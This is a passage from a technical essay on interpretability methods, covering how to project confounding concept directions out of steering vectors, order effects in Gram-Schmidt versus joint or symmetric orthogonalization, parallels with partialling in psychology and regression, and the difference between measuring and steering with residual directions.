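where g is the common factor, u_i is unique to concept i, and all of these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Any two of the concept directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a cosine of √½, or 0.71, with the factor.

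Now project k of these directions out of a target v_0. By symmetry, the removed component gives each of them the same weight c. For the residual to be orthogonal to any one of them, the following must hold:

0.5 = c × (1 + 0.5(k − 1))

This gives c = 1/(k + 1). Subtracting the k directions with this weight leaves

z = √½ [ g/(k + 1) + u_0 − (u_1 + … + u_k)/(k + 1) ]

The squared length of z is (k + 2)/(2(k + 1)), and its cosine with the factor is 1/√((k + 1)(k + 2)).

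| Related concepts projected out | Cosine with the common factor | Cosine with the target's unique part | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 22 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Projecting out 22 related concepts, the number that would be removed from each of 23 appraisals, removes almost all of the factor. This loss is hard to detect from the residual's length, because a residual with none of the factor would still have 0.71 of the original length. If the target's steering effect came entirely from the factor, projecting out one related concept would reduce the effect to 58 percent and projecting out 22 would reduce it to 6 percent, even after the researcher scaled the residual back to the original length.

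The loss is so large because the unique parts of many related directions average out. The mean of 22 of them has a cosine of 0.98 with the factor, so projecting out all 22 comes close to projecting out the factor. By contrast, projecting out 22 random directions in Llama's 2,048 dimensions would remove about 1 percent of the target's squared length and a similarly small part of the factor.

Real concepts rarely share one factor equally, so these figures are an illustration, not a prediction for appraisals. But they show that "the unique effect of pleasantness" depends on how many neighboring concepts the researcher projects out. Projecting out more of them is better if the shared factor is an artifact of the extraction method, but if the factor is arousal and the researcher wants to know what makes a voice sound angry, it removes more of what they are trying to study.

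A set of concepts can also be so large that projecting it out leaves nothing. In *Liar, Liar*, Gupta (2026) proposes a test for whether a deception vector acts by directly changing the probabilities of words such as "lie" and "honest." The test projects the output layer's directions for those words out of the vector. Doing this for the entire vocabulary of Llama 2 7B would reduce any vector to zero, because the directions for its 32,000 vocabulary items span all 4,096 dimensions. Gupta therefore restricts the test to a chosen list of words.

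### The debate over partialling in psychology

Psychologists face a similar choice with questionnaires. When two traits correlate, researchers often regress one score on the other and analyze the residual, which they call partialling. *The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) criticizes this practice with examples from research on aggression and psychopathy. Reactive aggression is a response to provocation, and proactive aggression is a means to a goal. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, so researchers partial out one to study the other.

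Their main objection is that it is hard to know what the residual measures. Evidence that a questionnaire measures reactive aggression applies to the full score, and the residual is a different variable. Someone with a high residual has a higher reactive score than their proactive score predicts, but may be less aggressive overall than someone with a low residual.

The residual is also noisier, because partialling removes variance that both questionnaires measured well and keeps nearly all of the error. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that does not come from measurement error. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.7, the residual of one after partialling out the other has a reliability of only 0.56.

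The argument for partialling is that two related traits can have opposite effects that hide each other. Suppose two traits correlate at 0.7, and some outcome depends only on the first minus the second. The first trait's raw score correlates at 0.39 with the outcome, while its residual after partialling out the second correlates at 0.92. Without partialling, a researcher would miss most of this relationship. The residual is then the right variable, provided the researcher describes it as a difference between two traits and doesn't call it by the original trait's name.

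Later work extended the criticism. In *Perils of Partialing Redux*, Sleep, Lynam and colleagues (2017) examined partialling for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, often studied together as the "Dark Triad." In *The Questionable Practice of Partialing*, Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) concluded that partialling is ill-advised, with rare exceptions, and recommended defining and measuring constructs so that researchers do not need it.

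Interpretability researchers are in a somewhat better position because they can steer with a residual direction and read what the model writes. This gives them direct evidence about the residual, which a psychologist cannot get from a regression. But naming the residual is still a problem. The residual of one component of empathy, as in the study by Ha and colleagues, should not keep that component's name merely because the researchers started from its direction.

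### Confounders measured with error

Projection and statistical control also depend on how accurately the researcher measures the confounder. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which both rise in hot weather. Suppose a researcher controls for people's ratings of how hot it felt instead of the actual temperature. Ice cream sales will still appear to predict drownings, because the ratings only partly capture the heat. Collecting more data makes this mistake worse, because the leftover association becomes more likely to reach statistical significance.

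The earlier example of co-occurring labels shows how much contamination can remain. B occurred in 80 percent of the examples with A and 20 percent of those without, and the difference in means for A was a + 0.6b. Now suppose an annotator records B incorrectly for a random tenth of the examples:

| | Share that really has B, if recorded as B | Share that really has B, if recorded as not B |
|---|---|---|
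| With A | 97% | 31% |
| Without A | 69% | 3% |

Within each column, B is still 28 percentage points more common among the examples with A. Balancing the recorded labels, or regressing on both, therefore gives a + 0.28b. Nearly half of the contamination remains, and more examples with the same error rate would not remove it.

Such errors are likely with psychological concepts. In the data of Tak and colleagues, the appraisals are each writer's ratings of their own experience. Other people who read the descriptions identified the writer's emotion only about half the time, compared with about 7 percent by guessing.

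Random labeling errors do less harm to vector projection. In this example, they shorten the difference in means for B by a fifth but do not change its direction, and projecting out a confounder depends only on the vector's direction. Errors that depend on A do change the direction, for example if annotators tend to see B wherever they see A.

Noise from small samples also turns the confounder's direction. Suppose the researcher wants to project out b but has an estimate whose cosine with b is ρ, and whose error is orthogonal to both a and b. Projecting this estimate out of a + 0.6b leaves

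a + 0.6(1 − ρ²)b − 0.6ρ√(1 − ρ²) n

where n is the direction of the error. The projection removes a share ρ² of the contamination and adds some noise of its own.

Researchers can estimate ρ² without knowing b, because it equals the expected cosine between two independent, equally accurate estimates of b. In Moshi, the speech model that Kuli studied, the angry directions estimated from two groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65. If the difference between the groups were only noise, projecting out one group's estimate would remove 65 percent of the contamination. Pooling both groups would raise this to about 79 percent, because this kind of error shrinks with more examples.

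### Removing what varies in neutral text

When researchers don't know which confounders to look for, they can project out the directions along which activations vary most on text unrelated to the target concept. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after noticing that influences unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and used principal component analysis to find the orthogonal directions of greatest variance. They then projected the top components, enough to account for 50 percent of the variance, out of every emotion vector.

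These components have no labels, so the researcher cannot assign them causal roles in advance. One may track the topic of a text, and another may track arousal, which can vary a little even in neutral text. A component with high variance can therefore still be relevant to emotion.

The 50 percent threshold applies to the neutral text, so it does not determine how much of an emotion vector the projection removes. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma with the same threshold, 205,200 newly generated stories and 500 neutral dialogues. The projection removed 18 percent of the variance in the emotion vectors, so they typically kept about 90 percent of their length. It changed the correlation between the vectors' second principal component and human ratings of arousal only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67.

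Projecting out the components computed from neutral text made a large difference in Khan and colleagues' two Qwen models. At the layers they studied, a single component accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in neutral text. A component this dominant probably reflects how the network scales its activations more than any property of the texts. Averaged over all layers, removing the neutral components raised the AUROC for recognizing emotions from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one. In the smaller model, the cosine between the direction from negative to positive emotions and a separately computed sentiment direction for tweets rose from 0.08 to 0.72.

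However, the projection did not improve a probe that predicted the sentiment of tweets from the eight emotion readings. In the smaller model, the probe's accuracy was 88.7 percent with the raw directions and 88.0 percent with the cleaned ones. The probe can probably learn to cancel a component that affects all eight readings, so it does not need the projection. Steering with a single direction has no such correction, which may be why the projection strengthened steering so much in these models.

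Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the Anthropic study on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the 50 percent threshold but using 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues as the neutral text. In one experiment, Hong steered the model with 35 emotions and measured how its preferences among activities changed. In Claude, emotions whose readings were higher for preferred activities also raised preferences when added, with a correlation of 0.85, but in Llama the correlation was −0.96.

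The neutral-text projection probably did not cause this reversal. Hong got the expected signs in an earlier, smaller experiment. That experiment used fewer kinds of activities, and its emotion vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the later ones. Hong attributes the reversal to the added activities, because steering with positive emotions made the model reject unsafe activities especially strongly.

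The neutral text has varied much more than the threshold. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used 40 neutral stories, which can yield at most 40 components, while Khan and colleagues used 12,810 neutral texts. *The Geometry of Yes*, a study of sycophancy, used 600 neutral stories on the same topics as its emotional ones. Matching the topics makes the components more likely to capture the topic differences that could have contaminated the emotion vectors. Neutral dialogues may miss variation that occurs only in stories.

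Many of these studies also don't compare the projected directions with the raw ones. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) projected out components from 250 neutral stories and then ranked 23 emotions by how strongly they registered in new stories. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average, compared with 12 expected by chance. The cleaned directions therefore distinguish emotions, but the raw directions might have done so as well.

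*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) derives the components it projects out from the emotion vectors themselves. It computes a vector for each combination of emotion and task, centers the vectors, and removes their top principal components, assuming these reflect differences between tasks. If the vectors vary more by emotion than by task, the method will remove emotional content. In Hollowell's 171 vectors, each averaged over many topics, the top component correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness. Projecting it out would have removed much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

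Neither Hollowell nor Hong varied the 50 percent threshold, and Khan and colleagues list the lack of a full threshold analysis among their limitations. For deception vectors, Gupta proposes dividing the steering effect of the residual by that of the original vector, repeating this for several confounder sets, and reporting the standard deviation of the results. A researcher could do the same for several thresholds or for random subsets of related concepts, and should also report how many components each threshold removes. In the Qwen models, every threshold from 30 to 70 percent would select the same single component at the chosen layers, so the results would be identical without testing the effect of removing more or fewer components.

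## Projecting in sequence or all at once

A researcher can remove the chosen confounder directions from the target one at a time or all at once. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same result only when the confounders are orthogonal to one another. Otherwise, the result of removing them one at a time depends on the order, and removing the second can bring back part of the first.

### Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization

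The best-known sequential procedure is the Gram-Schmidt process, which turns a list of overlapping vectors into orthogonal ones. The first vector stays as it is. The second loses its component along the first, and the third loses its components along the first two results:

u₁ = v₁

u₂ = v₂ − (v₂ · u₁ / u₁ · u₁) u₁

u₃ = v₃ − (v₃ · u₁ / u₁ · u₁) u₁ − (v₃ · u₂ / u₂ · u₂) u₂

The same procedure applies to longer lists, and researchers usually rescale each result to length 1 at the end. The component two vectors share stays with the earlier one. If v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of 0.6, u₁ has a cosine of 1 with v₁, and u₂ has a cosine of 0.8 with v₂. Reversing the order of the vectors swaps these figures. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) calls this dependence on order arguably the most critical drawback of the process.

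The problem gets worse with many similar vectors. In *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance*, Anglade, Lehalle and Massy (2026) wanted to measure how prominent different narratives are in the news. They wrote short descriptions of 12 narratives, such as extreme heat forcing governments to act, and used a text encoder to turn each description into a vector. Even the vectors for unrelated narratives had cosines above 0.9. The Gram-Schmidt process left the extreme-heat vector unchanged because it came first, but it changed the vector for conflict in the Middle East so much that the original Middle East vector was closer to the extreme-heat vector than to the new Middle East vector.

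To see how this can happen, suppose for simplicity that every pair among 12 vectors has a cosine of 0.93. The first result has a cosine of 0.93 with each of the other originals. The second result has a cosine of only 0.37 with its own original, and the twelfth has 0.28 with its own. Most of the drop occurs at the second vector because the first already contains most of what the twelve have in common.

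### Removing confounders one at a time

Suppose the target is v = (1, 1, 1), and the confounders are b = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both confounders have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Removing b from v leaves (0, 1, 1), which has no component along b. The dot product of this vector with c is 0.8, so removing c means subtracting 0.8c, or (0.48, 0.64, 0). But c points partly along b, so this subtraction changes the component along b from 0 to −0.48.

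| Procedure | Result | Dot product with b | Dot product with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove b, then c | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Remove c, then b | (0, −0.12, 1) | 0 | −0.10 |
| Remove both jointly | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Only joint projection removes both confounders. Sequential projection always produces a vector whose dot product with the last confounder is zero, so a researcher who checks only that confounder will think the procedure worked.

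In general, if v′ is the target after removing b, then removing c leaves a dot product with b of

−(b · c)(c · v′)

This is zero if b and c are orthogonal, in which case the order doesn't matter and projecting in sequence gives the same result as joint projection. If b and c are not orthogonal, a target that starts out orthogonal to one of them can still overlap with it after the other is removed. For example, (−0.8, 0.6, 1) is orthogonal to c, but removing b from it leaves (0, 0.6, 1), whose dot product with c is 0.48.

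Repeating the sequence reduces the error. In the example, each further round of removing b and then c multiplies the remaining error by the squared cosine between the confounders, 0.36. With a cosine of 0.9, the factor would be 0.81, and reducing the error to 1 percent of its size after the first round would take 22 more rounds. Joint projection removes the error entirely in one step.

Another solution is to apply the Gram-Schmidt process to the confounders before removing them. This replaces c with (0, 0.8, 0), the part of it orthogonal to b. Removing b and then this new vector from v leaves (0, 0, 1). Starting with c and replacing b instead gives the same result. So the order of the confounders doesn't matter if the target comes last and each step uses the orthogonalized confounder rather than the original.

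Brain imaging has the same problem, because researchers remove head motion and other disturbances from the recordings in separate steps. *Aberrant dynamic minimal spanning tree parameters within default mode network*, a study of autism, lists among its limitations that later processing steps may have reintroduced artifacts that earlier ones had removed. It cites carrying out the steps simultaneously as the solution.

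Joint projection has a drawback when two confounders nearly coincide, as "afraid" and "scared" do in Gemma. Their span includes the direction of the small difference between them, which may be mostly estimation error. Joint projection removes the target's entire component along that direction, just as it does along the direction the two confounders share. Projecting out only one of the near-synonyms, or their average, avoids this.

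### Order as a rule for dividing credit

The choice of order also determines which of two concepts keeps their shared part. Statisticians face the same choice when they divide the variation that correlated predictors explain. An online lesson from Penn State illustrates this with the blood pressure, weight and body surface area of 20 people. Weight and surface area have a correlation of 0.875. The total variation in blood pressure, measured as the sum of squared deviations from the mean, is 560 units. The following table gives the sequential sums of squares, which are the amounts each predictor adds to the explained variation when it enters the regression:

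| Order | Weight | Body surface area | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight first | 505.5 | 2.8 | 508.3 |
| Surface area first | 88.4 | 419.9 | 508.3 |

Weight explains 505.5 units if it enters first but only 88.4 if it enters second. Either predictor could explain the difference of 417 units, which goes to whichever enters first. The order has no effect on the final equation. In both cases, blood pressure rises by 1.04 units per kilogram at a fixed surface area, and by 5.83 units per square meter at a fixed weight.

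Steering effects divide in the same way. Take the earlier directions v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that an output score rises with the activation's dot product with v_B. If A comes first in the Gram-Schmidt process, adding A's unit vector to the activation raises the score by 0.6, and adding B's raises it by 0.8. If B comes first, A's vector has no effect and B's raises the score by 1. The squares of the two effects sum to 1 in either order, but A's share of that sum is 36 percent when A comes first and zero when B does. Putting B first is the right order here, because A affects the score only through its overlap with B.

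Researchers rarely know this in advance, so they need another reason for the order. A known causal order can provide one. For example, gaining weight increases a person's surface area, which is a reason to enter weight first. *Validity of self-reported concentration and memory problems* relied instead on earlier literature, which suggested that depression was the main predictor of such complaints. Depression and anxiety scores were strongly correlated among its patients, so the researchers replaced anxiety with its residual, which left the shared part with depression. This convention is reasonable, but a large coefficient for depression in such a model partly results from it and can't independently confirm that depression matters more.

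### What residualizing a predictor changes

Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, tested the effect of replacing a predictor with its residual, using the reading times of ten people who each read seven sentences. The predictors were the number of words in a sentence and the number of new arguments, roughly the people and things that the sentence introduces. The two had a correlation of 0.696. The coefficients are in seconds:

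| Regression | Per word | Per new argument |
|---|---|---|
| Each predictor alone | 0.437 | 1.512 |
| Both original predictors | 0.317 | 0.664 |
| Words residualized | 0.317 | 1.512 |
| New arguments residualized | 0.437 | 0.664 |

As in the earlier example of bond yields, residualizing the word count did not change its coefficient or the overall fit. Its standard error also stayed the same, because a regression on both predictors already credits each one only with what the other cannot explain. The coefficient for new arguments rose from 0.664, which was not statistically significant, to 1.512, which was clearly significant.

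The figure of 1.512 is not adjusted for sentence length, because the regression controls only for the part of sentence length that is unrelated to new arguments. Wurm and Fisicaro point out that this amounts to controlling for nothing. They also describe a study of speech production that residualized a predictor to confirm that its effect was real. The coefficient, standard error and test statistic came out exactly the same as before, which the researchers took as confirmation even though the result could not have been different.

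Residualizing one predictor can also make the other's effect much easier to detect. In Wurm and Fisicaro's simulations, one predictor correlated moderately with the outcome and the other weakly. When the predictors had a correlation of 0.35 with each other, the weaker one was statistically significant in 22 percent of the datasets. Residualizing the stronger one raised this to about 63 percent. *Environmentalism in the EU-28 context* gives an example from real data, a regression of energy efficiency on three measures of governance. The regression explains the same share of variation with or without residualizing (R² = 0.564), but residualizing raises the coefficient for control of corruption from 0.022, which is far from significant, to 0.164, which is significant.

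García García and colleagues defend residualizing against York, who argued in 2012 that it biases coefficients and standard errors and does not solve the underlying problem of correlated predictors. They reply that the residualized model is meant for a different question. Its coefficients describe the effect of the part of one variable that is unrelated to the others, which may be what the researcher wants to know.

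Whether the coefficients are biased therefore depends on what the researcher claims they estimate. As an estimate of the effect of a new argument at a fixed sentence length, 1.512 is badly biased. It is a good estimate of how much longer people take per new argument when sentence length varies along with it, but a regression on new arguments alone gives the same number and is easier to interpret. Wurm and Fisicaro note that residualizing also made the standard error for new arguments artificially small (0.305, compared with 0.477 in the regression on new arguments alone), so the defense doesn't justify the significance test.

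These results apply only partly to concept directions. Projecting v_B out of v_A does change a steering vector, because ordinary steering has no second predictor that would already exclude the shared part. But if a researcher uses readings along several directions as predictors in one regression, the regression already separates them, and projecting the directions out of one another first can undo some of that separation.

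### Methods that do not depend on order

The simplest method that doesn't depend on order is to project all the other directions jointly out of each direction. None of the residuals keeps the shared part, but they still overlap with one another. With two directions, the cosine changes sign, as described earlier. Wurm and Fisicaro found the same reversal for predictors when they residualized words and new arguments against each other, and the correlation went from 0.696 to −0.696.

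Symmetric orthogonalization, which the chemist Per-Olov Löwdin introduced, makes the directions orthogonal to one another while changing them as little as possible overall. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training models under several constraints at once, uses this formula:

E = S(SᵀS)^(−1/2)

The columns of S are the original vectors, and those of E are the new ones. SᵀS contains the dot products between all pairs of originals. If the originals have length 1, E is the orthogonal set with the smallest total squared distance from them. Reordering the columns of S only reorders the columns of E.

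For v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), the new vectors are about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The formula rotates each original vector about 18 degrees away from the other, whereas Gram-Schmidt rotates one about 37 degrees and leaves the other in place. The next table compares the methods for these two directions.

| Method | Cosine of new A with v_A | Cosine of new B with v_B | Cosine of new A with new B | Cosine of new A with v_B |
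|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-Schmidt, A first | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Gram-Schmidt, B first | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each projected out of the other | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Symmetric orthogonalization | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.32 |

Symmetric orthogonalization keeps both directions close to their originals, but steering with the new A still raises the reading along the original v_B, so the method doesn't work for experiments that must hold that reading fixed. It is useful when a researcher wants a set of separate directions and has no reason to favor any of them.

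Treating the directions equally is not always best. In the earlier example of co-occurring labels, where B's effect was three times as large as A's, B's direction was much cleaner than A's. Symmetric orthogonalization gives vectors with a cosine of 0.91 with the true directions, while the Gram-Schmidt process gives 0.98 if B comes first and 0.49 if A does. A researcher who knows which direction is cleaner should put it first, but a wrong guess can give a much worse result than symmetric orthogonalization.

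Anglade and colleagues used a variant that maximizes the smallest cosine between any new vector and its original, so that no narrative is changed drastically to improve the total. If all the pairwise cosines are equal, this gives the same result as symmetric orthogonalization. With 12 vectors and pairwise cosines of 0.93, every new vector has a cosine of 0.52 with its original. This is a large change, but much smaller than the change in the later Gram-Schmidt vectors, whose cosines with their originals are 0.28 to 0.37.

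They tested the method on about 61,000 HuffPost articles, using 12 narratives that each belonged to one of four news categories. With the original vectors, five of the narratives were on average less similar to articles in their own category than to other articles. After orthogonalization, all 12 were more similar to articles in their own category. For two of the three parenting narratives, however, the difference in similarity between parenting articles and the rest shrank. Orthogonalization may have removed something that parenting narratives share and that distinguishes them from other news. The test compared the new vectors only with the originals, so it doesn't show how well the Gram-Schmidt process would have done. Each new vector depends on the whole collection, so adding or rewriting one narrative changes every vector.

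In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use a joint calculation to steer several traits. They write the part of an activation that lies in the span of the trait directions as a weighted sum of those directions, set the weights to the values they want, and rebuild the activation. The order of the traits does not matter. It would matter if they set the dot product with each overlapping direction in turn, because setting the second would change the first. Each weight is proportional to the activation's dot product with that trait's residual direction, but changing the weight moves the activation along the original direction.

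Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. Without steering, the model preferred the sycophantic answer on 85 percent of the questions and the warm answer on 61.5 percent. Adding the two steering vectors in the ordinary way lowered these figures to 51.5 and 30 percent. Setting the weights jointly also gave 51.5 percent for sycophancy, but 43 percent for warmth. The model was still less warm than before steering, which they attribute partly to an intrinsic link between the traits. A version that adds fixed amounts to the weights reached 42 percent for warmth. By their formula, this version adds the same original directions as ordinary steering, so some of the improvement may come from different steering strengths and not from separating the traits.

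Another option is to average over all the orders. In regression, this is called the LMG method, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, and it is an application of the Shapley value from game theory. Each predictor's share is the average amount it adds to the explained variation. In the blood pressure data, weight's share is (505.5 + 88.4)/2, or 297 units, and surface area's is (419.9 + 2.8)/2, or 211 units. The shares add up to the total of 508, and the analyst doesn't have to justify an order. But surface area's share is 211 even though it adds only 2.8 to what weight explains. A predictor with no effect of its own can get a large share if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

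Averaging the unscaled Gram-Schmidt results for two unit-length directions subtracts half of the overlap from each. In the example, A becomes (0.82, −0.24) and B becomes (0.3, 0.8), which are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.07. Kuli's more successful correction for the angry voice in Moshi similarly subtracted half of the component the emotions shared. That success is a reason to try partial subtraction, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount for other concepts.

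Researchers can also report the unique and shared parts separately, without dividing the shared part among the predictors. For blood pressure, 88 units belong to weight alone, 3 to surface area alone and 417 to both, while 52 remain unexplained. This gives the reader more information than any division of the shared part. A complete breakdown is impractical with many predictors because the number of parts grows quickly, from 7 for three predictors to more than 8 million for 23 appraisals. Researchers can still report each predictor's unique part and the total that all of them explain together.

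The shared part can be negative. In one of Wurm and Fisicaro's simulations, two predictors correlated at −0.5 with each other, and each correlated positively with the outcome. Separately, they explained about 10 and 5 percent of the variation, but together they explained about 29 percent, because each masked part of the other's effect. The shared part is then about 10 + 5 − 29 = −14 percentage points. Because it is the result of this calculation, it need not correspond to any component inside the system.

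### The jealousy study

Shou and Guan's study of jealousy combines joint projection with a regression. They examined jealousy that comes from comparing oneself with someone more successful, and focused on two factors from the psychological literature, superiority (the other person did better) and relevance (the activity matters to the narrator's sense of self). The placebo was whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. They tested two Llama, three Qwen2.5 and three Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

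To extract the directions, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 200 pairs of short stories for each factor, for the placebo and for jealousy itself. The stories in a pair were as similar as possible except for the concept. In one superiority pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next singer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. Two researchers screened the pairs, and for each model the study kept only those on which the model's judgment matched the labels. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between the two sides of the pairs, taken at the last position of a prompt that asked about the concept. In the middle and later layers, the directions distinguished the two stories in unseen pairs with nearly 100 percent accuracy.

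Shou and Guan then took the directions for superiority, relevance and weekday, jointly projected the other two out of each, and rescaled the residuals to length 1. They left the jealousy direction unchanged. A second set of stories combined the factors freely. In one, a player who has dreamed of becoming the ace pitcher stays on the bench while a teammate gets the position. In another, the player joined the team only for course credit, and the teammate also fails to make the cut. Each story had a jealousy label from 1 to 5, with 5 if both superiority and relevance were present, 2 if only superiority was, and 1 otherwise.

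For each middle and later layer, Shou and Guan regressed the reading along the jealousy direction on the readings along the three projected directions. Superiority and relevance had large positive weights, and weekday had a weight close to zero. Toward the last layers, relevance gained weight relative to superiority and usually overtook it. The regressions had a high R² in the later layers of all eight models. They conclude that the models represent jealousy as a structured linear combination of superiority and relevance.

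However, the high R² is not evidence for the projected factors in particular, because the original directions would have given the same value. Provided that no original direction is a weighted sum of the other two, each of the three originals is a weighted sum of the three projected directions, and vice versa. A regression on either set of readings can therefore make the same predictions, using different weights.

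A simplified case with two factors shows how much the weights can change. Let s and r be the readings along the original superiority and relevance directions, and suppose these directions have a cosine of 0.6. The readings along the projected directions are

s′ = (s − 0.6r)/0.8

r′ = (r − 0.6s)/0.8

Now suppose that the jealousy reading equals s and does not depend on r at all. A regression on the original readings gives superiority a weight of 1 and relevance a weight of 0. In terms of the projected readings, the same jealousy reading is

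s = 1.25s′ + 0.75r′

The fit is perfect in both cases, but relevance now has a substantial weight. Raising r′ by one unit while holding s′ fixed raises s by 0.75, so the weight on projected relevance includes some of superiority's effect. Standardizing the readings, as Shou and Guan did, rescales the weights but cannot return the 0.75 weight to zero. The regression on the original readings had already separated the two factors, and projecting the directions first mixed their weights again.

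The size of this effect in the study depends on the cosine between the two directions. The weights hardly change if the cosine is close to zero, but if it grows from layer to layer, the projected weights become more similar even when the original ones stay the same. This could partly explain why relevance gains on superiority in the later layers, but in the two-factor case it could not make relevance overtake superiority unless the spread of the readings also changed.

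A high R² is also weak evidence that the factors combine linearly. In Shou and Guan's labels, relevance raises jealousy from 2 to 5 when the other person is superior and has no effect otherwise, so the two factors interact. But a regression that only adds their separate effects would still have an R² of 0.79 on these labels if all four combinations were equally common. Adding the product of the two factors to the regression and measuring how much the fit improves would test whether the model's jealousy reading follows the same pattern.

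The steering experiment provides better evidence that the factors matter. Shou and Guan added the projected directions to the activations for stories with low jealousy and subtracted them for stories with high jealousy. As expected, adding either factor's direction raised the models' jealousy ratings and subtracting it lowered them, especially in the middle and later layers. The weekday direction had little effect. Relevance was slightly better at raising the ratings and superiority slightly better at lowering them. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the activation's component along a factor's projected direction also lowered the rating.

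The contrast with weekday makes it unlikely that just any direction from the same extraction method would have worked. But as in the appraisal experiment, the steering used only projected directions, so it is not evidence that the projection helped. Repeating the steering with the original superiority and relevance directions, at the same strength and on the same stories, would test this.

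## Reading and steering with the residual direction

Shou and Guan used the same projected directions to measure superiority and relevance in the activations and to change them. A single vector is often right for only one of these uses, because when two concepts overlap, the vector that measures one concept alone differs from the vector that changes it alone.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

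Suppose a network writes concept A along v_A = (1, 0) and concept B along v_B = (0.6, 0.8), the two directions from the earlier examples. An activation that contains the amounts A and B is then

x = A v_A + B v_B

The dot product of x with v_A is A + 0.6B, so a text with a lot of B appears to contain some A. The residual direction of A, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with x is 0.8A, whatever the amount of B, so the residual is better for measuring A.

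For steering, the raw direction is better. Adding v_A adds one unit of A and no B, but the residual contains some of both:

(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 v_A − 0.75 v_B

If A is anger and B is fear, steering with the residual adds anger and takes away fear, and the researcher cannot tell which change affected the output.

Adding the residual still leaves the dot product with v_B unchanged, because the added A raises it by 0.75 and the removed B lowers it by 0.75.

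| Vector added | Amount of A | Amount of B | Reading along v_B | Reading along B's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_A | +1 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| A's residual, length 1 | +1.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.6 |

Whether A's residual or its raw direction can steer A without changing B depends on how later layers read B. If they use the dot product with v_B, adding the residual leaves B unchanged. If they have learned to correct for the overlap between the two directions, as B's residual does, adding the raw direction leaves B unchanged instead.

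Whether a researcher should measure or steer with the residual depends on what v_A and v_B represent. If they are writing directions, which describe how the network puts a concept into its activations, the researcher should measure with the residual and steer with the raw direction. If they are reading directions, whose dot products with the activation give the relevant scores, the researcher should measure with the raw direction and steer with the residual.

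### Weights and patterns in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two experimental conditions apart, then interpret its weights as a map of where brain activity differs. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why this can fail. In its simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first even though it contains no signal, so a surgeon who relied on such weights to locate brain activity could cut in the wrong place.

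Haufe and colleagues call the weights an extraction filter. The signal's activation pattern, by contrast, is how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Here that pattern is (1, 0), and the heartbeat's is (1, 1). Projecting the heartbeat's pattern out of the signal's leaves (0.5, −0.5), which points the same way as the filter.

A filter w can be converted into a pattern a with the covariance matrix of the data, Σ:

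a = Σw

In another of their examples, the two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel correlates with the condition at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2), so the channel without signal gets twice the weight. Multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix gives a vector proportional to (1, 0), the correct pattern. Brain-imaging studies such as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* now make this conversion before interpreting a classifier's weights.

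*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept directions in neural networks. In a simulation with two-dimensional activations, the concept lies along the first axis. Multiplying all values on that axis by 1,000 shrinks the classifier's weight on it in proportion, so the weight vector turns away from the concept, while the pattern still points along the correct axis.

For a yes-or-no label, a difference in means is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label, which makes it a pattern. It therefore estimates a writing direction if the labels are balanced. Probe weights are a filter. Projecting other concepts out of a difference in means turns the pattern into a filter, which helps with measurement but is a questionable way to prepare a direction for steering.

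### Overlap among the residuals

The same reasoning extends to any number of concepts. Put k directions of length 1 side by side as the columns of V, and let G = VᵀV be the table of their cosines. If no direction is a weighted sum of the others, G has an inverse, and one can compute

D = VG⁻¹

The product DᵀV is G⁻¹G, the identity matrix, so each column d_i of D has a dot product of 1 with its own direction v_i and 0 with all the others. Each d_i is also a weighted sum of the original directions. The only such sums orthogonal to all the directions other than v_i are multiples of the residual z_i, so d_i is z_i rescaled.

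The dot products among the columns of D are DᵀD = G⁻¹GG⁻¹ = G⁻¹. Dividing by their lengths gives the cosine between any two residuals:

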